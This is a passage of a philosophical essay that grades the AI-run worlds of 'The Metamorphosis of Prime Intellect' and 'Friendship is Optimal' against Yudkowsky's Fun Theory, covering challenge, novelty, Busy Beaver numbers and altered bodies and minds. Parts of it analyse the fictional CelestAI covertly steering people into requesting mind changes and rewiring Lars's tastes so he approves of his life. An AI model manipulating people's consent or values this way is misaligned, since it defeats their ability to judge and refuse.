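According to Williams, nobody had tried this before. Lawrence watches her prepare and thinks her success would be surprising but far from impossible. He could have Prime Intellect stop her with lightning or a tidal wave, but he decides against it because it would be cheating. Her victory therefore depends on his honesty. Any contest with a referee depends on the referee's honesty, so this doesn't seem to make her victory less real.

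Caroline's effort is real too, although not all of it is high-quality work. Planning and building the boat takes a lot of ingenuity, but rowing it mostly takes endurance. She does five thousand strokes, climbs to each end of the boat to relieve her cramps, and repeats this ten times before she lets herself sleep. When she lands, she has not spoken for so long that her first attempt comes out as a yelp, and it takes her a moment to recognize her own name. She would probably have skipped most of the rowing if she could. But she turned down a spaceship, so her goal was partly to reach Lawrence and partly to do it without help from anything like Prime Intellect.

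Lawrence's reaction shows how a designed challenge differs from a natural one. He decides that if Caroline arrives, he will hear her out and then make the planet bigger so that nobody can do it again. One commenter on "High Challenge" had noticed that an extraordinarily efficient way of doing something is an invention in the real world but often cheating in an online game, where the developers will change the game to stop it. Lawrence likewise treats Caroline's boat, a good invention, as a bug in his planet.

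Unlike a Death Jockey's performance, Caroline's journey has enormous consequences, because it leads to the end of Cyberspace. She doesn't expect this when she sets out, since she only wants to tell Lawrence what she thinks of him. After she arrives and learns how Prime Intellect works, she tells it that she has not considered herself human since the Change. She says people need something to fight, resist or work for, and now "all there is left to do is mark time".

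This is false as a description of the previous nine months, during which Caroline has been fighting, resisting and working almost without a break. She also has a motive to exaggerate, because she is trying to persuade Prime Intellect to reverse the Change. But she could fairly say that such a challenge is hard to find in Cyberspace. This one exists only because Prime Intellect lets Lawrence do things that other people can't.

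Williams doesn't show whether most inhabitants find any real challenge, so their grade for effort is "not shown". Cyberspace clearly fails the criterion of lasting consequences, because Prime Intellect restores everybody who dies and replaces whatever the inhabitants ask it to replace, and they can't change that through talent or patience.

### Challenges fitted to each pony

CelestAI starts with a large advantage because it can read people's minds and tell which tasks they want finished and which they want to be doing. It gives Light Sparks control of his pony body at once but leaves him to learn magic for himself. *The Person As Input* draws this distinction, and CelestAI applies it without Light Sparks having to write a contract.

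Game designers also routinely fit challenges to players, though in simpler ways. Dash (2009), in *elastic happiness*, describes how the racing game *Mario Kart* does this with what he calls elastic artificial intelligence. The computer's drivers get better as the player does, and human opponents receive advantages that help them compete. Dash thinks this makes the game more satisfying for most players, except for whoever is in the lead.

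The exception matters for Yudkowsky's question, because the leader drives better and gets less for it. Nobody has chosen the winner in advance, but the game has loosened the connection between how well people drive and how well they do. An outside process can interfere in a contest to different degrees:

- It can choose a task that is within the person's reach and then leave them alone.
- It can keep adjusting the task while they work on it, as *Mario Kart* does.
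- It can make sure that they succeed.

Teachers choose problems to suit their pupils all the time, and a pupil who solves one has really solved it. Yudkowsky rules out choosing for the pupil to win. For CelestAI, though, the difference may be small. A teacher can be wrong about what her pupil can solve, but CelestAI knows Light Sparks's mind well enough that it could probably predict whether he will master a spell before it lets him try. If it only gives him spells it knows he will master, it has in effect chosen for him to win.

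This needn't make his victory false. Yudkowsky allows that physics may determine the result of a race in advance, and Light Sparks still has to study even if his success is predicted. It seems more useful to ask what would have happened if he had studied less. If he would have failed, and CelestAI would have let him, then his success depends on him. If CelestAI would have quietly made the spell easier, then he is playing the game described at the start of "High Challenge", with the helper program hidden. The two cases could look the same to him, and to a reader who sees only the lessons that go well.

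CelestAI's instruction doesn't determine whether Light Sparks gets a lesson he can fail or a rigged one. If he wants to have earned his magic, CelestAI can satisfy that value only by leaving him free to fail. If he only wants to feel that he earned it, a rigged lesson would work as well and might be more reliable.

A defender of Equestria could add that in ordinary life nobody matches challenges to people, and the results are often bad. Many children sit through lessons that are far too easy or too hard, and many adults do dull jobs because they need the money. Yudkowsky wants good challenges to replace low-quality work, and somebody or something has to choose them.

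That is a fair defence of choosing people's challenges for them, but not of deciding how the challenges turn out. Equestria meets the criteria for effort and experience, at least for Light Sparks, but the story doesn't show whether it meets the one for victory.

Equestria does somewhat better than the Death Contracts on lasting consequences. Light Sparks keeps the magic he learns, and he lives among ponies who remember what he did. But failure has few consequences for him, since CelestAI will keep him fed, healthy and alive even if he never masters a spell. With his consent, CelestAI could make him care more intensely about small successes. Yudkowsky considers something similar in "Emotional Involvement" and rejects it. He thinks people may eventually need new emotions, but that the strength of each should match the long-term impact of the events it responds to. Attaching strong feelings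 to whatever is easy would maximize happiness but abandon the aim of living well.

### The last chapter

Caroline ends the Change with an argument about people who have reached something like the "YOU WIN" screen. Some inhabitants of Cyberspace have learned to have Prime Intellect stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains, and never do anything else again. Caroline argues that, given unlimited time, everybody will end up like this, and that if such people count as dead, the Change will cause more deaths than it prevented. The ratio for reversing the Change falls from 4.6 to just above one. Lawrence then orders Prime Intellect to stimulate his brain, the ratio drops to 0.999, and Prime Intellect breaks down.

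In the last chapter, Caroline and Lawrence find themselves young and naked on an Earth with no other people and no manufactured objects. They travel to the Ozarks, have children and try to restart the human race. Lawrence dies forty-two years after the fall of Prime Intellect, and Caroline dies thirty-one years later. In his notes, Williams says they find another day of life worth working for "simply because it's not a thing they can be sure of having".

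One could take this to mean that people need to be mortal. A person with endless time can try again after any failure, so losing only delays her. A mortal who spends ten years on one project gives up others for good, which makes the choice matter. Death also gives ordinary work a purpose that nobody has to invent, because people who don't find food will starve. Caroline spent centuries looking for danger in Cyberspace, but no contract could give her that kind of purpose. The last chapter also brings back many of the events to which Yudkowsky says our strongest emotions are attached.

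But Williams's explanation refers to uncertainty, and people can be uncertain about things other than survival. An immortal could lose a friend's trust, an election, or the chance to be first to prove a theorem, and trying again wouldn't undo the loss. Mortality also isn't enough to make life interesting. The gamblers in Williams's notes are mortal, but they find winning a second million "just a grind" because they have no serious chance of losing.

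Caroline's behaviour supports this second reading. While still immortal, she rows for half a year with complete concentration because she might not arrive, and she suddenly feels alive when she discovers that the Change could be reversed. Although she is excited by the prospect of destroying the world she lives in, her reaction suggests that she had been missing the ability to do something that mattered and might not work.

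The last chapter doesn't show which of the two explanations is right, because too much changes at once. Caroline and Lawrence lose their immortality, but they also lose the machine that did everything for them, and they gain children who would die without their care. In *So what happend to the Transmigration?*, a note on his unfinished sequel, Williams says that a lack of purpose is one of his characters' biggest problems, and that he had found a purpose himself in experimenting with building materials. Restarting humanity would give almost anyone a purpose, whether or not they were going to die.

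Williams also leaves open whether the two of them are mortal. In his notes on the novel, he suggests they might wake up in Cyberspace in an unwritten ninth chapter, in which case Prime Intellect may have staged their whole life on Earth to keep them happy in the long term. The sequel starts from the assumption that everybody does wake up there, although he warns it won't be quite that simple.

If so, Caroline spent seventy-three years working for days she was always going to have. Her experience and effort would be real, but her survival would be no more of a victory than a Death Jockey's. Those years would amount to a very long Death Contract that she never signed. This would also be awkward for the view that people need to die, because the value Williams finds in those years would have come from believing in death rather than from death itself.

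Yudkowsky sides with the second reading. His cancer example implies that nobody should keep death around just to make life more exciting, and he doesn't want to return to the savanna, where people too injured to walk starved to death. But he concedes part of the case for mortality. Each time people remove an event that their strongest emotions respond to and don't replace it, the world becomes a little less involving. He thinks they would need new major events in their lives, and his main suggestion is creating a child.

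Caroline and Lawrence have children in the last chapter, but so do people in Cyberspace, where humans have multiplied enormously since the Change. The difference is probably that on the empty Earth, a child's life depends on what its parents do.

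## Testing whether novelty lasts

A person may have plenty of good challenges this year and still run out of them eventually. Yudkowsky takes up this worry in his 2008 essay *Complex Novelty*, starting with Peer, a character in Greg Egan's *Permutation City* who has carved 162,329 table legs and looks forward to reaching 200,000. A part of Peer called his exoself gives him a new vocation at random intervals. Before the table legs, he spent sixty-seven years studying the brain, wrote more than three hundred comic operas, and proved new results in group theory. He found each vocation completely absorbing while it lasted.

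Yudkowsky finds this horrifying. Peer has altered his own mind to make table legs fascinating, so he might as well have made himself enjoy tic-tac-toe. Worse, the latest leg teaches him nothing he hadn't learned from the previous 162,328. Yudkowsky says he might carve one himself if there were something to learn from it.

Yudkowsky takes the passage to mean that Peer has run out of better things to do. One commenter thought instead that the exoself had just happened to pick table legs after some harder subjects. The commenter seems to be right, since Egan says in the passage that the intervals are random and that Peer will soon move on. But Yudkowsky is asking how much there is to learn before table legs are the best thing left, and that question doesn't depend on Peer.

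### How learning uses up fun

Yudkowsky's main example is the Rubik's Cube. Someone who has never seen anything like it has to discover several general ideas to solve it. One is the "operator", a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves almost everything else in place. Another is parity, an odd-or-even property that explains why some arrangements are impossible to reach. A second scrambled Cube may still be enjoyable, but those ideas are no longer new, and the solver would probably learn less even from a four-dimensional Cube than from the first one.

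Learning is fun, but each insight makes later problems easier and less interesting. If the set of problems were fixed, smarter people would get through it sooner because they generalize faster, and Peer should make himself stupid enough to find every table leg a new challenge. Yudkowsky answers that the set isn't fixed. A chimpanzee can spend a lifetime on tasks that would bore a human, but it can't understand a Rubik's Cube, and humans seem to have many more ways to have fun.

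Yudkowsky defines a mind's Fun Space as the problems that are neither trivial nor impossible for it and that it can still learn from. As the mind learns, some problems become too easy and leave its Fun Space, while others that were impossible become merely very hard and enter it. For example, someone who has solved a Rubik's Cube will find it easier to invent group theory.

Greater intelligence would have the same effect on a larger scale, if Yudkowsky is right that understanding some ideas takes a bigger or better-designed brain. He notes that Egan seems to believe humans can understand anything understandable. If Egan is right, extra intelligence would mostly make people run out of new things to learn sooner. Yudkowsky doesn't argue the point in this essay.

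### The growth argument in numbers

A mind that can hold N bits of information can represent about 2ᴺ different problems, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible descriptions. Most of these will be trivial, impossible, or repeats of the same lesson. Yudkowsky supposes, for the sake of argument, that the number of fun problems grows at the "ridiculously tiny" rate of N². He thinks even that would give people more fun than they could handle.

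| N | Fun problems (N²) | All representable problems (2ᴺ) | Share that are fun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 | about 1 in 10 |
| 20 | 400 | 1,048,576 | about 1 in 2,600 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 1,099,511,627,776 | about 1 in 690 million |

As a mind grows, the share of possible problems that are interesting collapses, but the number of interesting problems keeps rising. Almost every possible problem could therefore be as dull as another table leg, and the mind would still have more to do than before. This is a good answer to the argument that interesting problems must be running out because they are rare.

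This doesn't show that there are enough fun problems. Someone who solved one a week would finish all 1,600 in about thirty-one years. Yudkowsky is relying on real minds having a far larger N. If N were a trillion, N² would be 10²⁴, and a person solving one problem every second would need about thirty million billion years. But N² is an assumption. If the number of fun problems stopped growing beyond a certain brain size, making brains larger still wouldn't reduce boredom, even though 2ᴺ would keep doubling.

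The table also leaves out the mind's speed. Going from N = 40 to N = 41 adds 81 fun problems, and each further step adds two more than the last. Whether these new problems keep a mind occupied depends on how much faster it works as it grows. If its speed also rose as N², it would finish each batch of new problems in less time than the last, and would have to grow faster and faster to stay interested.

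In *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky (2002) had made the bolder claim that Fun Space grows exponentially with intelligence. He based this on the step from apes to humans and admitted that he lacked the mathematics to demonstrate it. The later argument depends on a much weaker claim, but both versions rest mainly on comparing humans with other apes, which is weak evidence about minds a thousand times larger than ours.

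### The Busy Beaver analogy

Yudkowsky also considers how Fun Space might collapse. Perhaps there are only so many ideas as deep as parity. People would collect them all, then the shallower ones, until they had nothing left to discover but facts like 845 times 109 is 92,105. He uses a problem in the theory of computation to suggest that this won't happen.

A Turing machine is a simple imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. It is always in one of a fixed number of "states", which determine what it does next. Some machines eventually stop, and others run forever. The Busy Beaver number for N is the largest number of steps that any machine with N states can take, starting from a blank tape, before it stops. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

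No single program can calculate the whole series. If you knew the value for N, you could run any N-state machine for that many steps, and if it hadn't stopped by then, it never would. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every machine, whether it ever stops. The numbers also grow faster than any computable formula. Yudkowsky suggests that each new record-holder must therefore behave in an interesting new way that nobody could have summarized in advance, which would give a mind with infinite time an infinite series of insights.

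Yudkowsky calls arguments of this type "dangerous tools to employ in debate" and says that they support his conclusion inconclusively, by loose analogy. The caution seems justified, because a machine can run for a very long time without anyone learning much from it. He also expects readers to object that they wouldn't enjoy studying slightly larger Turing machines forever, and replies that novelty is only one dimension of fun. One commenter asked what use it would be to solve the 254th Busy Beaver problem, and another couldn't see how endless irrelevant mathematics was better than endless table legs.

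When Yudkowsky wrote, mathematicians believed that the fifth Busy Beaver value was 47,176,870 but had not proved it. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proved it using Coq, a program that checks formal proofs. This was the first new Busy Beaver value in more than forty years. The proof decides whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops, which is over a thousand times as many machines as Peer has table legs. Few people would enjoy settling them one at a time. The fun was presumably in finding methods that worked on many machines at once and leaving the repetition to a computer.

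The sixth value is much further from being found. Yudkowsky gave a lower limit of about 2.5 × 10²⁸⁷⁹. By 2022, researchers had shown that the value has more decimal digits than the universe has atoms. In June 2025, one contributor raised the limit twice within nine days (Quanta Magazine, 2025). bbchallenge's *BB(6)* (2026), a page by the online collaboration that settled the fifth value, explains that finding the sixth requires solving a problem similar to the Collatz conjecture. That unsolved conjecture is about what happens when you repeatedly halve a number if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd. bbchallenge's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly bulletin, describes a machine with 372 states that never stops, although the usual axioms of arithmetic cannot prove this.

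These results fit the idea that larger machines demand new insights. But they also show how quickly a series can leave Fun Space, since an infinite supply of insights is little use to someone who can't reach the next one. The fifth value took decades, the sixth may be out of reach, and mathematicians will need stronger axioms somewhere before the 372nd.

### Repetition, surprises and discovery

Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* argues that losing boredom, like losing sympathy or consciousness, would remove most of the future's value. Novelty matters in the particular games, projects and ideas that fill a life. People needn't be bored by more general activities that they repeat, such as breathing and, in a sense, thinking. At the other extreme, changing the colour of a few pixels doesn't make a video game level new.

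Yudkowsky illustrates the upper limit with a conscious chess program that finds every game fresh until it can watch its own code and sees itself running the same search repeatedly. He thinks a mind in that position could reasonably choose not to be bored by the search, since the games are different. For the same reason, critics shouldn't fail a world just because its inhabitants' lives seem repetitive when described abstractly enough, since every possible world would fail that test.

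An efficient machine doesn't need boredom. If its only goal were to make paperclips, it would look for better methods until looking wasn't worth the effort, then use the best one forever. Yudkowsky says humans want a steady trickle of new things for its own sake.

The first commenter on the essay asked whether it described humanity's idea of boredom or just Yudkowsky's. The commenter argued that many people are happy to do what works year after year, and that they want a new car for status, not because they expect to learn from it. Another commenter replied that such lives probably vary more than they appear to, and that people would find real repetition unbearable. A third said some people can play *Mario Kart* thousands of times with great pleasure.

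The objection is reasonable, and the test should allow for it. A world fails if people who want something new can't find it, or if whoever runs the world has removed their desire for it. Someone going bowling every Thursday is not enough to make it fail.

The ninth law in *31 Laws of Fun* adds that people shouldn't know exactly how their lives will improve. Yudkowsky got the idea from a computer game that showed him from the start every ability his character could acquire. He asks readers to compare two worlds in which people gain new abilities with age, one where everybody knows what is coming and one where older people refuse to discuss it. He thinks his will to live would be stronger in the second, because he would want to find out what happened next, but he knows of no good experiment to back this up.

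Several game designers disagreed with Yudkowsky in the comments, arguing that players later regret irreversible choices they had to make without knowing what the options led to. Another commenter said that being unable to learn what other people already knew about his future would feel like a lack of agency. Yudkowsky accepted that a game full of irreversible choices has to give players advance information, but thought a better game would have fewer such choices. A sensible version of the rule would let a world hide gifts, but not facts that people need to make a decision.

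Both worlds also contain a machine that knows far more than any inhabitant. The inhabitants could still enjoy discovery if Yudkowsky is right that mystery is personal, as he concludes in an earlier essay, *Joy in Discovery*. If you don't know how your own hand works, it is a mystery to you, whatever your neighbour knows. He points out that if only the first person to find something out could enjoy it, Newton would have used up much of the fun in physics. And if the universe is infinite, somebody far away already knows the answer to every question.

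This seems right about knowledge that other people merely have, but knowledge that anyone can get by asking is more of a problem. A commenter on the essay stopped enjoying adventure games once he could find the solutions online, because he couldn't help looking them up when he got frustrated.

### Williams's objection

Williams rejects Fun Theory in his notes on the novel, but he doesn't say whose version he has read. The notes' 2002 copyright date is weak evidence of when he wrote them, because his note on the sequel has the same date but mentions events of 2007.

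Judging by the content, Williams was most likely answering Yudkowsky's *Singularity Fun Theory*, dated 25 January 2002. Williams objects to the argument that people will find fulfilment in greater intelligence, and he discusses the Rubik's Cube. The argument and the Cube both appear in that essay, but the match isn't proof, because *Complex Novelty* uses the Cube too. The 2002 essay was in circulation that year. In *Re: Post Singularity Earth*, a mailing-list exchange archived by November 2002, somebody suggested that people who had run out of things to explore should "hit the suspend button" until their protons decayed. Yudkowsky answered "You have fun" and linked to his essay.

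He objects that fun and happiness are states, while life is a process. People enjoy solving a Rubik's Cube because completing it changes them. He had seen this change stop in the professional card counters he sat with in casinos. These blackjack players, who track which cards have been dealt, could count a whole table without thinking, and the game visibly bored them even when tens of thousands of dollars changed hands in an hour. Their records showed that even the spectacular losses were only dips in a rising total.

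Yudkowsky could accept nearly all of this. The card counters had learned what they could from blackjack, just as people do from the Cube. In *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky says that smarter minds get bored faster only relative to a particular problem, and he would expect them to move on to larger ones. He wants emotional rewards for all the smaller problems along the way, as well as for the final goal.

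Still, the card counters were free to move on and didn't. Williams compares them to people with a hundred million dollars who risk jail for another hundred million. People sometimes keep playing a game they have exhausted, particularly if it pays well, and a larger Fun Space wouldn't help them.

Williams's other argument, which is harder to answer, is that immortals who grow from time to time must also "un-grow", or they will run out of room. This applies whether they grow by enlarging their brains or by having children. At present, decay and death make room. Williams thinks a stable immortal society would need some kind of managed un-growth, such as gradual forgetting or a periodic reset like the one in the film *Vanilla Sky*. He expects people to find any workable version unpleasant, but suggests that it may be necessary for a practically infinite amount of pleasantness. The alternative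 is to rewire people to be happy without growing, and he doubts that they would still be human, or even alive.

### How long growth could last

Yudkowsky's own figures partly support Williams. The eighth law of fun says that a person's life should get better and better. In the essay behind it, Yudkowsky asks how long that could go on if life had to improve by 2% every year and its quality grew as the cube of brain size:

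1. Over 350 years, an annual improvement of 2% multiplies the quality of life by about 1,000.
2. Because of the cube, this requires a brain ten times as large.
3. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, enough for eighty tenfold increases.
4. Eighty times 350 years is 28,000 years.

Even this figure is generous, because it assumes the brain starts at one atom. A human brain has about 10²⁶ atoms, which leaves fifty-four tenfold increases, or about 19,000 years.

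If people can be satisfied with growing by a fixed number of bits each year instead of a fixed percentage, their minds could last until the end of the universe in many versions of cosmology. Yudkowsky doesn't know which kind of growth people would need. He notes that our senses tend to notice proportional differences and that larger minds may lay down larger memories, which both suggest percentages. He also concedes that known physics rules out living forever, though he keeps a little hope that it is incomplete. He argues that people may have extremely long and good lives before they run out of room, but he doesn't really refute the claim that they will run out.

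Forgetting could then restore novelty. Yudkowsky defines novelty, roughly, as something learnable that a person's earlier insights don't cover, so someone who had completely forgotten the Rubik's Cube could discover parity again, and it would be new to her. But her life would not be getting better over the long run, and she would not be growing stronger.

Mild forgetting is harmless enough. One commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* noted that people who eat strawberries every six months don't seem to enjoy them less each time. Erasing all memory is more troubling. In *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky imagines people erasing their memories so they can live through an episode of *The X-Files* believing the danger is real. He asks whether the person inside the episode is still the one who consented, and whether she would agree to have her old memories back. The same questions apply to Caroline,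 because Williams suggests that Prime Intellect might deal with her anger through "a controlled forgetting".

### Cyberspace

People in Cyberspace don't seem to lack new things to learn. The Busy Beaver numbers are the same there as anywhere else, and Prime Intellect can make any puzzle that someone asks for. But when it replaced the physical universe with a record of the properties that matter to humans, it presumably lost everything interesting that scientists hadn't yet discovered, which was an enormous source of novelty. An excerpt from Williams's unfinished sequel, apparently set before this happened, shows what that could include. More people are observing from outside the galaxy than from within the Solar System, because many of astronomers' unanswered questions are about things out there.

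The other source of novelty was the aliens whose worlds it shut down. Yudkowsky suggests in *In Praise of Boredom* that civilizations with similar ideas of boredom would find each other worth visiting, partly for the art.

Neither loss explains why the main characters are unhappy. Williams's explanation is that they can't grow in a direction that interests them, and Fun Space helps to show how this happens. Prime Intellect grants most wishes, so many things that used to be difficult are now trivial. But the problem Lawrence cares about most, repairing Prime Intellect, is impossible because it has locked him out. Cyberspace has therefore narrowed his Fun Space from both sides. Caroline has centuries to learn "useless skills", and she does learn them, but they don't replace the course her life was on.

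Yudkowsky's N² counts the problems that a mind could enjoyably work on, whether or not it cares about them. In *Singularity Fun Theory* he does ask for both. His recipe for endless fun is emotional involvement in a constantly expanding supply of new problems. By that standard, Williams has found a fault that Fun Theory already recognizes. The fault isn't simply that Cyberspace blocks people's interests, because any decent world would block Fred's interest in killing. Lawrence and Caroline have a better complaint, since nobody would have to die for them to pursue theirs. (Reversing the Change would be another matter.)

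It is unclear whether anyone in Cyberspace becomes more intelligent. Lawrence's rule forbids Prime Intellect to alter people without permission, so they could presumably ask it to make them more intelligent, as some ask it to stimulate their pleasure centres. Williams finds the idea of fulfilment through augmented intelligence "entirely unconvincing", and his main characters look for relief elsewhere. Prime Intellect itself has certainly grown, and in the excerpt each of its component processors is about a hundred times as intelligent as a human.

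Cyberspace is also badly suited to pleasant surprises. Anyone can probably order Prime Intellect to reveal a puzzle's answer. Since it isn't allowed to interpret people's minds, it can't easily find out what would delight them.

Cyberspace meets the criterion of supplying new things to learn, although it offers less than the universe it replaced. It doesn't meet the criterion of continuing improvement for Lawrence and Caroline, and the novel doesn't show whether it does for anyone else.

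### Equestria

CelestAI has fewer of these problems. If a pony values learning, CelestAI has to provide it, and it can read her mind to know what would be new to her. It can also keep pleasant surprises secret. Light Sparks learns magic from scratch, and if a mystery only has to be unknown to the person exploring it, it doesn't matter that CelestAI already knows every spell.

Novelty is harder to sustain after ten thousand years. A mind of fixed size has a finite number of possible states, so an immortal one must eventually repeat itself. A human-sized mind would take unimaginably long to do so, but would run out of lessons worth learning much earlier. CelestAI could then make the pony more intelligent, let her forget things and learn them again, or change her so that she no longer minded repetition.

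CelestAI's instruction doesn't settle whether it should make a pony cleverer or have her forget a little. Hardware shouldn't be an obstacle, since it has converted whole planets. It needs consent to alter a mind, and a pony who loved understanding things would probably agree to become cleverer. One who mainly wanted to remain herself might prefer to forget a little instead. CelestAI can also arrange for ponies to ask for a change, so a request wouldn't prove the idea was theirs.

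CelestAI may well find it easiest to change a pony so that she doesn't mind repetition. As long as she can be bored, CelestAI has to keep finding new things for her. If she agrees to give up boredom, it can satisfy her remaining values with something as repetitive as carving table legs. Yudkowsky would regard this as losing one of the things that make the future worth having, but CelestAI's instruction allows it if the pony consents. Lars, content with drink and sex since CelestAI altered his mind, is already partway there, whereas Peer still gets a new vocation now and then.

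*Caelum est Conterrens*, a spin-off by Chatoyance, explores different kinds of immortality in Iceman's setting. It is only secondary evidence, because another author's CelestAI can't show what Iceman's would do, but it suggests that the premise allows more than one kind of endless life. Light Sparks's lessons don't show which kind he would have. They show that CelestAI gives a new arrival plenty to learn, which earns a pass for the early years, but the grade for lasting novelty is still "not shown". A scene from a typical day long after he had mastered magic would be a better test. If he was still happy then, a reader would need to know whether he had grown cleverer, forgotten his first spells, or stopped caring that he had cast every spell before.

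## Testing what is felt against what is approved on reflection

If Light Sparks had stopped caring that he had cast every spell before, his days would feel as good to him as ever. Two claims in Yudkowsky's essays bear on whether that would be enough. The first is that a good life fully engages people's senses, bodies and brains. The second is that feeling good is not sufficient, because people who think about what they would become may refuse a pleasant existence, as Yudkowsky refuses life as a "happy blob". He distinguishes human nature, which is what people are, from "humane nature", which is what they wish they were. The contrast between what people feel and what they approve on reflection summarizes several of his essays, but the terms are not his.

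### Running from a tiger

Yudkowsky's essay *Sensual Experience* compares two ways of escaping a tiger. In a computer game, the player holds down the W key while a picture of a tiger bounds after her. On the savanna, she runs on her own legs with the sun on her shoulders and the grass brushing her shins. The savanna is far more vivid, but Yudkowsky doesn't think this is because the physical world has some special quality that computers lack. A computer screen, he points out, is as real as a tiger. He gives three other reasons:

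- The program behind the game's tiger is much simpler than an animal, so the player has fewer ways to interact with it.
- Less information passes between the game and the player. A screen takes up part of her vision, while running fills all of it with movement and occupies more of her visual cortex.
- The information arrives in the wrong format. The player gets no sense of depth from using two eyes and no signal of motion from her organs of balance. She feels no wind on her skin and no strain in her muscles.

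Better technology could fix all three. On this account, it is no objection to Cyberspace or Equestria that a computer runs it.

Yudkowsky explains the dullness of office work in the same way. He doubts that a random moment on a motorcycle feels better than finally getting a program to work, but programming gives him "no wind on my face", because his ancestors never wrote code and left him no brain areas for it. One commenter went into nursing to avoid a cubicle and found intensive care both intellectually demanding and physically satisfying, including mixing drugs and changing dressings. Another preferred books to films and liked pen-and-paper role-playing games best, though they offer the senses almost nothing. These tastes suggest that a world should pass if vivid experience is available, whether or not everyone wants it.

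Cyberspace and Equestria both pass the test of vivid physical experience. Caroline's body works well in Cyberspace, and she uses it intensely. Ponies eat, run and have sex, with no screen between them and Equestria. But the test doesn't measure whether people approve of their lives on reflection, which is important. A torture chamber would also pass, and Caroline still hates the world she lives in after centuries of vivid experience.

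### A pony's body

Yudkowsky wants more than a good copy of the savanna. If something were clever enough to rewrite human brains without breaking them, it could add new senses, new limbs, and the brain areas to go with them. He mentions an early experiment in which researchers connected a computer cursor to neurons in the brain of a "locked-in" patient, who could move only his eyes. At first the patient tried to move his paralysed arm, and the cursor jerked around the screen. After practice, he reported that controlling it didn't feel like anything, and he simply moved it, much as he would once have moved a finger.

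Becoming a pony is a much larger change of the same kind. New arrivals give up their hands and walk on four legs, and a pegasus like Rachel gains wings. Flying under her own power sounds like the sort of experience Yudkowsky has in mind. She skips the patient's awkward practice because CelestAI installs the necessary skills during uploading. That seems reasonable if most people want to be able to walk and don't especially want to learn how. Ponies' senses may not be richer than ours overall, though, since CelestAI has also taken away most of their pain.

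One drawback of vivid senses is that they can make almost any task absorbing. Taste helped our ancestors learn what to eat, but food companies now design products to exploit it. Yudkowsky guesses that somebody has eaten 162,329 potato chips, which he considers even less novel and challenging than carving that many table legs. The essay ends with an old online remark by someone who wanted a sense for regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text. Yudkowsky quotes it as a reminder that perhaps not everything should be a sensual experience.

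### Does approval after the change count?

A new body also requires a changed mind. In *Changing Emotions*, Yudkowsky uses changing sex as his example of something that is easy to describe but would take an enormous amount of work. Even a week in a body of the other sex would require changes to the brain's map of the body and to the skills stored in the brain. A martial artist would have to practise for another year or let an AI adjust her reflexes. Yudkowsky isn't sure whether this would disrupt personal identity, but he considers it a serious change, unlike uploading, which he calls informationally trivial.

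Readers of *Friendship is Optimal* often worry about uploading itself. One argument, in a TV Tropes entry, is that everyone who uploads is dead and only copies live on in Equestria. If Yudkowsky is right, uploading matters less than what CelestAI does to people as they enter.

Changing someone's brain as thoroughly as her body would be harder still. Her old circuits recorded her memories, so with only the new ones she might find those memories incomprehensible or repellent. Yudkowsky suggests keeping both sets of circuits so that she could still remember her earlier self with sympathy.

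Yudkowsky's example of a sex change drew objections. One commenter, a trans woman, thought he had assumed that gendered behaviour is fixed in the brain at birth. In her experience, gender identity works like any other social identity. Another suggested that living in a different body and letting the brain adapt might be close enough to what most people mean. These are good reasons to distrust the example, but the general warning applies at least as strongly to becoming a pony. Yudkowsky notes that a sex change at least has a well-tested destination, since minds of both sexes already function in human society, while nobody has tested a human mind in a pony's body.

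He allows for such changes with superintelligent help, which CelestAI can provide. But the summary in *SEQ RERUN Changing Emotions*, a later LessWrong discussion thread, recommends proceeding "slowly and conservatively even then". CelestAI changes how people move and whom they find attractive in a single step.

It also ignores the advice in *31 Laws of Fun* to change the environment before minds and to keep mental changes small. CelestAI could easily let people keep their human bodies and tastes, but its instruction rules out human bodies, so it changes people's tastes. A human body might also have ended Lars's misery. Prime Intellect rebuilt people's surroundings and left their minds alone unless they asked, so Cyberspace does better on this criterion. One result is that Caroline can still object to living there.

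Lars no longer objects, and he would presumably say that CelestAI did him a favour. A commenter on *31 Laws of Fun* suggested a story in which the saved and the damned go to the same fiery pit, but the saved have had their minds altered to enjoy it. The saved would all recommend the pit, but this is very little evidence that it is good, because the alteration would have made them approve of it however bad it was. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about emotions: "Make the wrong shift, and you won't want to change back."

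Some of what people say after a change should still count. Adults judge their lives with different minds than they had at twelve, and few of us would let their twelve-year-old selves overrule them. Yudkowsky asks why a past self's wish to change back should bind the present self, and the same could be asked about a past self's disapproval.

How much a person's opinion of their new life counts depends partly on which part of their mind has changed. If CelestAI gives someone the reflexes to gallop and she then finds that she loves galloping, her opinion is worth something because she formed it herself. But CelestAI altered Lars's enjoyment of being a pony, which is what his opinion is supposed to be evidence about. A better witness would be someone who had both the old circuits and the new ones, and who could remember how it felt to despise ponies and still prefer his new life.

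### Pain in proportion, or none

*Serious Stories* starts from an argument that a good life must contain some pain, because a world where nothing goes wrong has no stories worth reading, and nobody would want to live in a world that isn't worth reading about. Yudkowsky takes this argument seriously but notes that most people go for years without assassins shooting at them, and their lives don't seem emptier for it.

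Yudkowsky is more troubled by the imbalance between human pain and pleasure. Losing fifty dollars hurts about 2 to 2.5 times as much as gaining fifty dollars pleases, but the gap is far wider at the extremes. Even a very skilled lover working for hours may not produce pleasure as intense as the agony a novice can inflict in seconds. He therefore isn't surprised that people seeking strong sensations mix pain into their pleasures.

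Yudkowsky considers two remedies. The first is David Pearce's proposal, in *The Hedonistic Imperative*, to abolish suffering in all sentient life through genetic engineering and nanotechnology. The redesigned creatures would be motivated by "gradients of bliss", moving from good states towards better ones. Yudkowsky thinks this is probably feasible. Some people have congenital analgesia, a total absence of pain, and he has never heard of them finding weak pleasures unbearable instead. They must check themselves for cuts and burns, but he guesses that a painless urge to avoid damage could do the job of pain.

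The second remedy, which Yudkowsky calls "the path of courage", removes only the pain that grinds down and destroys a mind, and makes people strong enough to bear the rest, including broken legs and broken hearts. Penalties would be proportionate to mistakes, so touching a hot stove would still leave a painful blister, but glancing away for two seconds wouldn't put anyone in a wheelchair for life. Yudkowsky prefers this path, but he admits that he hasn't lived both ways and may just be afraid of the bigger change, and he ends the essay with "I don't know."

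| | Ordinary pain | Pain that can destroy a mind |
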